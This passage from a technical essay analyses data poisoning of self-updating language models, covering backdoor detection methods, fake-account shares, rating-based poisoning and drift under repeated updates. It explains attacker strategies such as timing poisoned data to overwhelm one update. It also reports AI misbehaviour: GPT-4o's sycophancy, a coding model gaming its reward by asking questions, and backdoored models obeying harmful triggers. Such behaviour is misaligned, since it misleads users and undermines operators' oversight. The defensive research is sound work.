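The trait can also be harmful. In another test, all 970 training examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria of a task, under a system prompt that asked for this. With that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples were of this kind and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

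Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression that has one weight for the task and one for the trigger. A penalty keeps both weights small. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty holds back the task weight and the trigger weight, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so the limit depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. For 250 poisoned examples, the limit is 14%.

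The effect has limits. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, which the formula doesn't explain. When the poisoned share was so low that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the effect. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests trained only small LoRA modules. Still, an operator can't assume that diluting suspicious data makes it safer, or that a dataset is harmless because a model trained on it alone behaves well.

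### Looking for poison inside the network

Some defences apply robust statistics to a network's internal representations instead of its gradients. An input's representation is the vector that one layer computes from it. A network that has learned a backdoor must detect the trigger somewhere in its layers, so the representations of poisoned examples can differ from those of clean ones.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a method for image classifiers. They train a network on all the data, then run one round of filtering for each label on the network's representations of the images. They remove 1.5 times as many images as they suspect are poisoned and retrain from scratch.

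They tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small training images for each of ten labels. In each test, they added 250 or 500 images of one class, each with a small mark and the label of another class. Before filtering, the network usually misclassified about 90% or more of marked test images as the attacker intended. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean images more varied. It did not work on raw pixels, where the poisoned images don't stand out enough.

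Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimization methods, the family that includes SEVER, and found that they did not reliably detect the poisoned images. These methods are designed to protect average accuracy, which a backdoor leaves intact.

Their own method is guaranteed to work only if the two groups of representations are far enough apart. If both have variance at most σ² in every direction, the squared distance between their means must be at least 6σ²/ε. At ε = 5%, the means must be about 11σ apart. At ε = 0.00016%, the share of poisoned data for the largest model Souly and colleagues tested, they would have to be about 1,900σ apart.

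Later attacks kept the representations of poisoned and honest images closer together. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of 800 images were poisoned. The filter was allowed to flag 135, but in most tests it flagged none of the poisoned ones. Variation among the honest images can also make the poisoned images harder to detect. Suppose the honest representations have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 2.5% of the images are poisoned and lie 5 away from the rest in the second direction. The poisoned images raise the variance in that direction from 1 to only 1.6, so the filter picks the first direction and removes honest images.

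SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the data before looking for outliers. It robustly estimates the covariance of the honest representations, then stretches or shrinks the data so that the honest variance is 1 in every direction. In the example, the second direction then has the largest variance, 1.6, and the false points stand out. SPECTRE scores the points with a variant of Dong and colleagues' entropy scoring, which can catch outliers in several directions at once.

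The table shows how often marked test images fooled the retrained network in one of the CIFAR-10 tests. The older filter already failed at 250 poisoned images in this test.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older filter made things worse by removing clean images. In an attack with 62 poisoned images that looked correctly labelled, SPECTRE found all of them and the older filter found none.

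The robust covariance estimate needs on the order of d²/ε² points in d dimensions, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per label and each representation has 4,096 coordinates. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the data to at most about 100 dimensions. No fixed number of dimensions worked for every attack, so Hayase and colleagues choose the number each time based on the strength of the outliers that remain visible after filtering. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images on one dataset but was at most 50% accurate on another.

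### Detection in language models

A model that writes text has no small set of labels for grouping its training examples, so the honest examples in one group can vary widely. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that summarize computer code. Without a defence, every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% poisoned data. The filter's usual settings were not the best ones in six of nine scenarios. With 5% poisoned data, better settings cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 4%, but with 10%, no setting brought it below 99%.

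At 1% contamination, the filter did best when it used ten or more directions of large variance, but at higher rates it usually did slightly better with one to three. An operator who doesn't know the contamination rate can't easily choose how many to use.

Le and colleagues also tried the filter on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% poisoned data. Even with filter settings chosen for the attack, the three types of backdoor still worked 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time after filtering. In the last case, 99.92% of the remaining examples were clean, so the filter had removed more than nine tenths of the poisoned ones, but the few left were enough to plant the backdoor in full. Across their main experiments, the share of poisoned examples removed poorly predicted whether the attack would still work.

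GradSentry, which scores each example's gradient separately, did better on Llama-2-7B. Zhao and colleagues report that after filtering at 10% contamination, the planted behaviour did not appear in any of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. They point out that clustering methods can fail when poisoned examples are too sparse to form a cluster, a problem that separate scoring avoids. But the lowest contamination they tested was 1%, about 6,000 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model Souly and colleagues tested.

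Other methods look at the outputs in the training data. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that relies on poisoned responses resembling one another more than clean ones do. Clustering a large training set by this similarity takes a lot of memory, so the method first discards many of the clean examples.

An operator can also search the finished model for triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports tests on six models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in which the researchers had planted backdoors. They tried single tokens as triggers and measured how often each one produced the unwanted behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The search measures conditional error directly, so it doesn't depend on how small a share of the training data was false. Longer triggers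 are much harder to find, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs.

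## Whether user input fits the contamination assumptions

These guarantees apply to a self-updating model only if its operator has an upper bound on the hostile share of the input, hostile input leaves honest input unchanged, and honest input is worth learning from. How well user input meets these conditions depends on the product, and companies have published little about it.

### Products that learn from their users

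Cursor trains at least two models on its users' behaviour. Besides Composer, there is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

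0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. The model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Because each reward is bounded, crude sabotage of this scheme has little effect. If hostile users made up 10% of the audience and rejected every suggestion, the model would show a suggestion only if honest users accepted it at least 27.8% of the time, instead of 25%. A hostile group that concentrated on one obscure software library could do more damage, since it might outnumber the library's honest users.

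OpenAI also trains ChatGPT's models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though in occasional updates and not every few hours.

Neither of Cursor's accounts mentions screening out hostile users. Jackson and colleagues regard users as a safeguard, in addition to the tests before each release of Composer, because people with work to do won't put up with a model that cheats. That is a reasonable expectation of honest users. OpenAI's description of its release process covers automated tests, expert trials and small experiments with users, but doesn't mention screening ratings. The companies may screen their data without saying so, since publishing the method would help attackers.

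### People, accounts, messages and tokens

The size of ε depends on which unit the operator counts. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1,000 are hostile. Each honest user has one account and supplies one training example of 100 tokens. Each hostile user has ten accounts and supplies a total of 111 examples of 500 tokens each. The last column of the table gives the optimal error σ√ε under a covariance bound, assuming a constant of 1 and the same σ for every unit.

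| Unit | Hostile | Honest | ε | σ√ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% | 0.03σ |
| Accounts | 10,000 | 999,000 | 1% | 0.10σ |
| Examples | 111,000 | 999,000 | 10% | 0.32σ |
| Tokens | 55.5 million | 99.9 million | 36% | 0.60σ |

Which row applies depends on the unit the training step averages over. If it averages the loss over tokens, one person in a thousand controls more than a third of the update.

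A cap of one example per account would reduce ε from 10% to 1% here, and an identity check that limits each person to one account would reduce it further to 0.1%. The cap discards no honest data in this example because every honest user sends only one message. In a real service, it would discard much of what the most active honest users supply, who may also be the most skilled. Even with both measures, 1,000 hostile examples remain, four times the number of documents that planted a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

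One hostile user makes up a larger share of a smaller user base. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to single organizations, and in a company with 200 programmers, one hostile employee is 0.5% of the users.

### How many accounts are fake

Social networks publish some of the best-known estimates. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), fake accounts made up about 4% of the people who used Facebook daily in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Meta also acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These counts are a poor guide to ε because, as Facebook (2019) explained, a spammer may try to create a million accounts from one internet address, and the company removes them before they count as active.

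Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that its automated systems had found 99.9% of those 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them. That percentage covers only accounts that Meta acted against, so it doesn't measure how many fakes went unnoticed. Counting people is even harder because Meta doesn't require them to link their accounts and, according to its *Earnings Presentation Q2 2026* (2026), has to estimate which accounts belong to the same person.

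Review sites are a closer comparison for a model that learns from ratings, because a false review can be worth money. Tripadvisor received 31.1 million reviews in 2024, about 8% of them fake, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. Trustpilot removed 7.4% of its 2024 submissions as fake, up from 6.1% a year earlier, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. Google blocked or removed 292 million Google Maps reviews in 2025 and published just over a billion, according to Samantaray (2026), *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*. The blocked or removed reviews were about 22% of the total, although a review can break Google's rules without being fake.

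These figures count the reviews that the sites caught. Training is affected by the share that gets through, which could be much lower or, if detection is poor, higher. A rising figure may also reflect better detection. Tripadvisor (2025) attributes 54% of the fraud to businesses and their associates praising themselves, and a company that sells software might have a similar motive to make a coding model prefer its product.

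Chatbots have attracted fake accounts on a large scale too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with the models, an average of about 670 each. Someone who wanted to poison a model's training instead could use the same network of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, sometimes with other companies' help. It has since tightened its checks on the types of account that were most often abused.

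No operator of a self-updating model appears to have published an estimate of the hostile share of its training data. An operator could get a rough estimate by investigating randomly chosen accounts. If none of 1,000 accounts were hostile, the true share would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the investigators could recognize hostile accounts.

### Limiting the influence of each rater

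A cap on the number of ratings doesn't limit how far each rating can move the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. It assumes that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the response. A single dishonest rater out of k can make one of the standard methods it examines perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, the rater gains a large influence on the outcome by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

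A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method can do k times worse than the best policy, measured by the raters' average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Both can leave nearly all raters dissatisfied.

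Their alternative compromises a little on both discouraging lies and finding the best policy. It fits the feature weights separately for each rater, takes the median across raters, and allows for the uncertainty in each fit. Under further assumptions, a rater gains little by lying, and the result approaches the best policy as data accumulate. But the guarantee needs a great deal of data. The error bound contains the terms √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k the number of raters, and n the number of ratings per person. With 10 features and 1,000 raters, the first term is 0.1. With constants set to one, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take a billion ratings from each person. The method may do better in practice than this bound suggests, but it seems better suited to a small panel of raters than to the users of a chat service.

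Weighting raters by reputation is another option. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that identifies the most accurate raters over time and gives them more weight. This requires a way to judge accuracy, which is easier for code that either runs or fails than for advice. It also gives an attacker a reason to rate accurately for months before attacking.

### When nobody knows the share

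Like the median, efficient high-dimensional methods can reach the optimal order of error for Gaussian data without knowing ε, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note. But an operator needs to know ε, or at least an upper bound on it, to say how far off the estimate might be.

The share of false points, ε, can't be determined from the data alone. If the false points follow the honest distribution, a dataset with 5% contamination looks exactly like a clean one. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out the consequences for the mean of a one-dimensional normal distribution. They assume only that ε is at most 5%, and look for an interval that contains the true mean with high probability and is as narrow as possible when ε is small.

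Suppose the data look like clean draws from a standard normal distribution. The true mean may be 0, or it may be 0.02 with 5% false points placed to hide the difference. The false points can hide it everywhere except in the far tail, beyond about 2.6, where the clean draws alone would be more frequent than a standard normal distribution allows. A direct calculation suggests that detecting this excess takes roughly ten million draws. If the true mean is 0.01, the false points can hide the difference up to about 5.1, and detecting it takes about four trillion draws. A statistician who knew that the data were clean could rule out means of 0.02 and 0.01 with 10,000 and 40,000 draws, respectively.

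In general, Luo and Gao prove that the shortest possible interval has a length of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

compared with 1/√n + ε when ε is known. The first term remains even if there is no contamination at all. A statistician who merely suspects contamination pays for the suspicion.

Diakonikolas and colleagues find that the same formula holds in d dimensions with n/d in place of n, so a model with a billion parameters needs a billion times as many examples as a model with one parameter for a region of the same width.

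Restricting the adversary helps, but not knowing ε still makes confidence intervals wider. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study mean-shift contamination, where the bad points are as noisy as the good ones. If the noise variance is unknown as well as ε, the interval can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving its length takes at least 256 times as much data.

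Thumbs-up ratings present a similar problem. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds that intervals for a success rate are also fundamentally harder to construct when ε is unknown. With one rating per user, the data have no tail to examine. If half the ratings are positive and up to 5% are false, the honest approval rate could be anywhere from 47.4% to 52.6%, however many ratings there are.

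These results matter less to an operator than they might seem to. If the operator has a trustworthy ceiling of 5% on the share of bad data, the median of a large normal sample is never off by more than about 0.07 standard deviations under Huber contamination, and the operator can quote that figure. An adaptive interval improves on it only slowly. But the ceiling has to come from outside the data, for instance from an investigation of accounts, and if the true share is 10%, none of these intervals is guaranteed to contain the true value.

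### Poisoning a model through ratings

Hostile users can see the model, adapt to it and coordinate. According to Anthropic, one of the three companies redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Strong contamination allows for this behavior because it assumes that a single adversary who has seen everything chooses all the bad data. Theorems for strong contamination are therefore a better guide here than those for Huber contamination.

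A user who can only write prompts and rate responses has less freedom than that adversary, because the model itself writes the text it is trained on. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then approves that statement. Most of their experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and they checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main tests they trained on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users.

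On multiple-choice questions, the attack raised the share of answers that endorsed an invented animal from 5% to 65%, and the share that endorsed false financial news from 34% to 81%. The figure for financial news was still 73% when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so an operator who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

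On open-ended prompts, the poisoned model wrote a particular kind of insecure code in 60% of its solutions. But when asked about the invented animal or the financial news, it went back to its original answers in every test with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training.

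The training method also mattered. Most of the tests used KTO, which learns from ratings of individual responses. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the reported rates were much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. The experiments covered few topics, and Hillel and colleagues note that commercial services may have safeguards they couldn't test.

A cap on ratings per account would force the attacker to use more accounts but wouldn't prevent the attack. With at most ten ratings per account, 200 poisoned ratings take 20 accounts, and the reseller in Anthropic's report ran 20,000. Results about adversaries who can change only the labels don't apply either, because this attacker also writes the prompts.

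### Honest users who copy hostile ones

Robust statistics allows the bad data to depend on the honest data, but assumes the honest data doesn't depend on the bad data. This assumption can fail because users influence one another. Suppose 1% of the examples are hostile, and each one leads four honest users to send something similar. If the similar examples count as contamination, ε is 5%. If they count as honest, ε is still 1%, but the attacker has shifted the honest distribution in the direction they wanted, and a robust method will accurately estimate the shifted distribution.

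*The Like Trap* (2026) simulates this kind of influence in a recommendation system that shows users posts similar to the ones they have liked. The attacker publishes posts in five stages. During the first 100 rounds, the targeted users liked many posts from the first two stages, which led the system to show them posts from later stages. Posts from the last stage appeared mainly after round 100. The users were language models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro, and the pattern was similar across several of them. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't measure how strongly people would respond.

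Hostile users can also recruit each other in public. The best-known case is Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that the company shut Tay down after 16 hours because its exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive messages.

Random subsampling doesn't fix the problem of honest points that aren't independent. Blanc and Valiant showed that subsampling removes the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the sample, but their proof assumes that the honest points were drawn independently.

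Delaying training helps more. Samantaray writes that when Google detects a sudden burst of spam reviews of a business, it removes them and temporarily stops accepting new ones. An operator who waited a week before training could likewise discard everything from accounts banned in the meantime and look for bursts of similar messages. But the data would then come from an older version of the model, which undermines the main advantage of a self-updating model. Cursor releases new versions often to avoid training on older data, which Jackson and colleagues expect to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it is useful.

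### When honest ratings mislead

Even if every user is honest, the average of what they reward may be a poor target for training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

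OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

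This can happen without any false data. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the user score has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.6w and 0.7 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer has the higher total only when w is above 1. A robust estimate of the user scores would return the same 0.6 and 0.9, since there are no false data to filter out.

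The new model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, which didn't measure sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had skewed the training. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

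Cursor had a milder version of this problem. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions instead. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

One repair is to measure results that users discover later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor already tracks whether Composer's edits remain in the user's code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. But with rarer feedback, each update would contain fewer honest examples, so a fixed number of hostile ones would make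 up a larger share.

Another safeguard is to test each update on data that users can't influence. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studied a system that turns feedback into written instructions for a model, without changing its weights. Poisoned feedback repeatedly produced instructions that contained the attacker's rule, but none beat the existing instructions on clean test data, so the system rejected them all. When 5%, 10% or 20% of the test answers were poisoned too, the system adopted instructions containing the rule and kept them. That system required each candidate to improve on the current version, but Cursor's check on Composer looks only for significant regressions. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged could pass Cursor's check even if the test data were clean.

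## The tolerable fraction when a model updates repeatedly

A self-updating model carries the error from each update into the next. An attacker whose effect on any one update is too small to notice can keep pushing the model in the same direction for months. The tolerable fraction of bad data therefore depends on the number of updates and on whether anything counteracts the resulting drift in the weights.

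### How the errors add up

Suppose the operator bases each update on a robust estimate of the average gradient. Under a covariance bound, that estimate is off by at most b = Cσ√ε, where C is a constant that depends on the method. With step size η, the error moves the weights by at most ηb in each update.

As in the earlier example of robust gradient descent, honest data pull displaced weights back if the honest loss curves upwards by at least ξ in every direction. Let D(t) be the distance after t updates between the weights and the best ones for honest data. For a quadratic loss and a small step size,

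D(t + 1) ≤ (1 − ηξ) · D(t) + ηb

The pull grows with the distance and balances the push at b/ξ. A model that starts at the best weights therefore never drifts further than

Cσ√ε/ξ

If the honest loss is flat in some direction, nothing undoes the errors in that direction. After T updates they can add up to

ηTCσ√ε

For example, let C = σ = 1, ε = 1% and η = 0.01, so that b = 0.1. Composer's fastest pace, one release every five hours, gives about 1,750 updates a year. (This treats each release as a single step, though a release may involve many.) In a flat direction, the attacker moves the weights by 0.001 per update, which adds up to 1.75 after one year and 3.5 after two. With a curvature of 0.5, the distance never exceeds 0.2, and the attacker needs about a month to reach half of that.

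An operator who can accept a displacement of 0.1 can solve these formulas for the largest tolerable ε. Doubling the number of updates doubles the drift in a flat direction. Because the drift grows in proportion to √ε, the operator has to cut ε to a quarter of its value to compensate.

| Updates | Time at one every five hours | Tolerable ε, flat direction | Tolerable ε, curvature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
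| 100 | 3 weeks | 1% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 6 weeks | 0.25% | 0.62% |
| 1,750 | 1 year | 0.0033% | 0.25% |
| 17,500 | 10 years | 0.000033% | 0.25% |

A weak pull offers little protection, because it takes about 1/(ηξ) updates to have much effect. With a curvature of 0.5, that is 200 updates. If a weight matters only for a phrase that appears in one prompt in a million, the curvature is at most about 0.000001 and the pull would need 100 million updates, or 57,000 years, so the flat case is the relevant one for backdoors.

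The flat case also assumes that every error points the same way. Errors of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, and after 1,750 updates they would typically add up to 0.04 instead of 1.75.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker who controls all or some of the new data can shift a simple model that learns as it runs. Their intrusion detector keeps an average of recent network traffic and raises an alarm for anything further than a fixed radius from it. An attacker sends traffic just inside the radius, which drags the average towards an attack the detector should catch. If the average covers 1,000 points and all the new traffic comes from the attacker, the attacker needs 3,000 points to move it three radii. If the attacker sends only 10% of the traffic and honest traffic stays centred where it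 was, the expected displacement never exceeds 0.11 radii. This limit assumes the detector keeps accepting all the honest traffic.

Kloft and Laskov also considered a detector that never discards old data. Each new point then counts for less than the one before, so an attacker needs about 19,000 points to move the average by three radii. But the detector also becomes slow to follow genuine changes in traffic. The operator of a self-updating model faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to shrink the step size over time.

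Some lasting error is unavoidable when honest participants disagree, so these limits are not only a result of pessimistic analysis. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* bounds this error from above and below. With 1% bad participants, a curvature of 0.5, and honest gradients whose average squared distance from their mean is 1, gradient descent with a good robust rule ends within about 0.04 of the lowest possible loss. No method can guarantee a gap smaller than about 0.003. For losses that aren't convex, *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) proves the weaker result that training with a constant bias b can still reach a region where the squared gradient is of order b². This doesn't limit how far the weights have moved.

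No operator appears to have published C, σ or ξ for a self-updating model. An operator could estimate σ from the gradients of different users. The curvature is harder to summarize, because a large network's loss is nearly flat in many directions and curves downwards in others, where errors would grow. The optimizer also matters. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a small but consistent gradient can move a weight as far as a large one. It is also unclear how large a displacement is harmless. These numbers affect the percentages in the table but not the fourfold rule.

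### When the bad data arrive

The table uses the same ε for every update, but an attacker can choose when to act. If 0.1% of the total data across 100 equal-sized updates is false, and all the false data arrives in one update, it makes up 10% of that update.

Concentrating the false data in one update is a poor strategy for causing slow drift, because it produces a single error of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 (in units of ηCσ). If the attacker spreads the same data evenly over 100 updates, the error in each is √0.001 ≈ 0.032. In a flat direction these errors add up to 3.2, which moves the weights ten times as far.

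An attacker gains by concentrating bad data in one update if that pushes the update past the point where the defence fails. Across 100 updates, an overall share of 0.5% is enough to fill half of one update. If the model updates every five hours for a year, 0.03% is enough. No robust estimate is reliable when half the data is bad. A filter may fail at a lower share if the operator has set it for the average. For example, a filter that discards the most extreme 0.2% of each update will leave nearly all of the bad data in an update where it makes up 10%.

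Pooling the data helps. If the operator draws each update at random from the last 100 collection periods, the block is spread out again and its share returns to about 0.1%, although some of the data are then three weeks old. A limit on how far the weights may move in one update also helps, because it bounds the damage a captured update can do. Caps on each account need to apply over months as well as within each update.

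Experiments on language models point the same way. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. The schedule also affected how long the backdoor lasted under later clean training. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The stage of training may matter as well. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the relation between the amount of poison and its effect changed during training, for both gibberish and language switching.

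### Defences with a memory

A filter applied to each update separately can't distinguish a small, consistent bias from noise. Suppose honest users' gradients have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and every bad user submits +1. In a single round, about one honest user in six lies beyond +1, so the bad users don't stand out. Averaging each user's gradients over 100 rounds makes them distinguishable, just as averaging each user's batch did, because an honest user's average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 while a bad user's average stays at 1.

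Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved this formally in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. If an aggregation rule doesn't track which participant sent which gradient, as is true of the median, the trimmed mean and most other popular rules, there are problems on which its excess loss stays at or above order εσ²/ξ, however long training lasts. This bound grows without limit as the curvature ξ shrinks toward zero.

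Their remedy is momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · g

With β = 0.99, the noise in the example falls from 1 to about 0.07, while a constant push stays at 1. Applying a robust rule to these averages leaves the attacker far less noise to hide in. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with this method, the average squared gradient falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T if all honest participants draw from the same distribution. They also trained an image classifier on 25 computers, 5 of which were bad in most of the attacks, and momentum generally improved every aggregation rule they tried.

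They also found that some robust rules drift even without an attacker. A skewed distribution can have a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, so every update based on the median is off by 0.24 in the same direction. When they trained models on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before, the models that used median-like rules learned only the two most common digits. A self-updating model would lose a little of what unusual users need with every release.

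In principle, the operator of a chat service could keep a running average for each account. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would take 28 gigabytes per account. Sketches of the size Lee and colleagues used would take about 9 kilobytes, although sketching can hide an attack. Many accounts would also supply too few examples for a useful average.

Even with momentum, the error due to disagreement among honest participants remains. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* proves that without momentum, the error due to noise is unavoidable too. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) finds a similar error floor for a method that also fixes the length of each step. The method's error approaches that floor as K^(−1/4) over K steps, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many steps.

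A more basic limit is that history helps only if the same participants are bad in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the bad participants can change each round, their lower bound applies to every method. They suggest registering participants in advance. Without registration, an attacker with thousands of accounts can use each one briefly and discard it.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, studied participants who occasionally switch between honest and bad behavior. Averaging gradients over many rounds can then do harm, because a participant who has become honest still sends an average that includes earlier false gradients. Their method uses mostly small batches but occasionally, at random, uses a much larger one. It computes how much the robust estimate changes when the batch size doubles, and scales up that change to compensate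 for how rarely it checks. On average, the result is as accurate as if every batch had been large. The method loses almost nothing if the set of bad participants changes in about √T of T rounds. For 1,750 updates, that is 42 changes, or one every nine days. Like the momentum result, the guarantee assumes that honest participants have the same data distribution.

An algorithm can also use history by tracking which sources have looked suspicious. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where the same sources report in every round and the statistician has to commit to an estimate each time. If a filter starts afresh in each round and has error δ each time, the total error over T rounds, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, can reach δ√T. The paper's algorithm keeps a weight for each source and applies the filter to everything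 the source has reported so far. A source that has lost weight doesn't get it back, which limits the harm bad sources can do over all the rounds. The total error is of order δ · log T.

With δ = 0.1, 1,750 rounds and constants set to one, the total falls from 4.2 to 0.75. If the same bound held for gradients, the worst drift in a flat direction after a year would fall from 1.75 to about 0.31. Doubling the number of updates would then roughly halve the tolerable ε instead of quartering it. But the theorem doesn't cover training, because it assumes that honest reports don't depend on earlier estimates, whereas honest gradients depend on the current weights. It also requires the same sources in every round, and around 1.75 billion of them for 10,000 dimensions, 1,750 rounds and ε = 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

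### Poison in more than one stage

Experiments on staged training show that the effects of poisoned data can persist after they seem to have disappeared. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught it to refuse harmful requests, and then trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests that contained an ordinary-sounding phrase.

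When 2% of the refusal examples (90 in total) were poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Clean preference training with DPO then reduced its success rate to nearly zero. The table shows the final success rates for the smallest model when either or both stages were poisoned.

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
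| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

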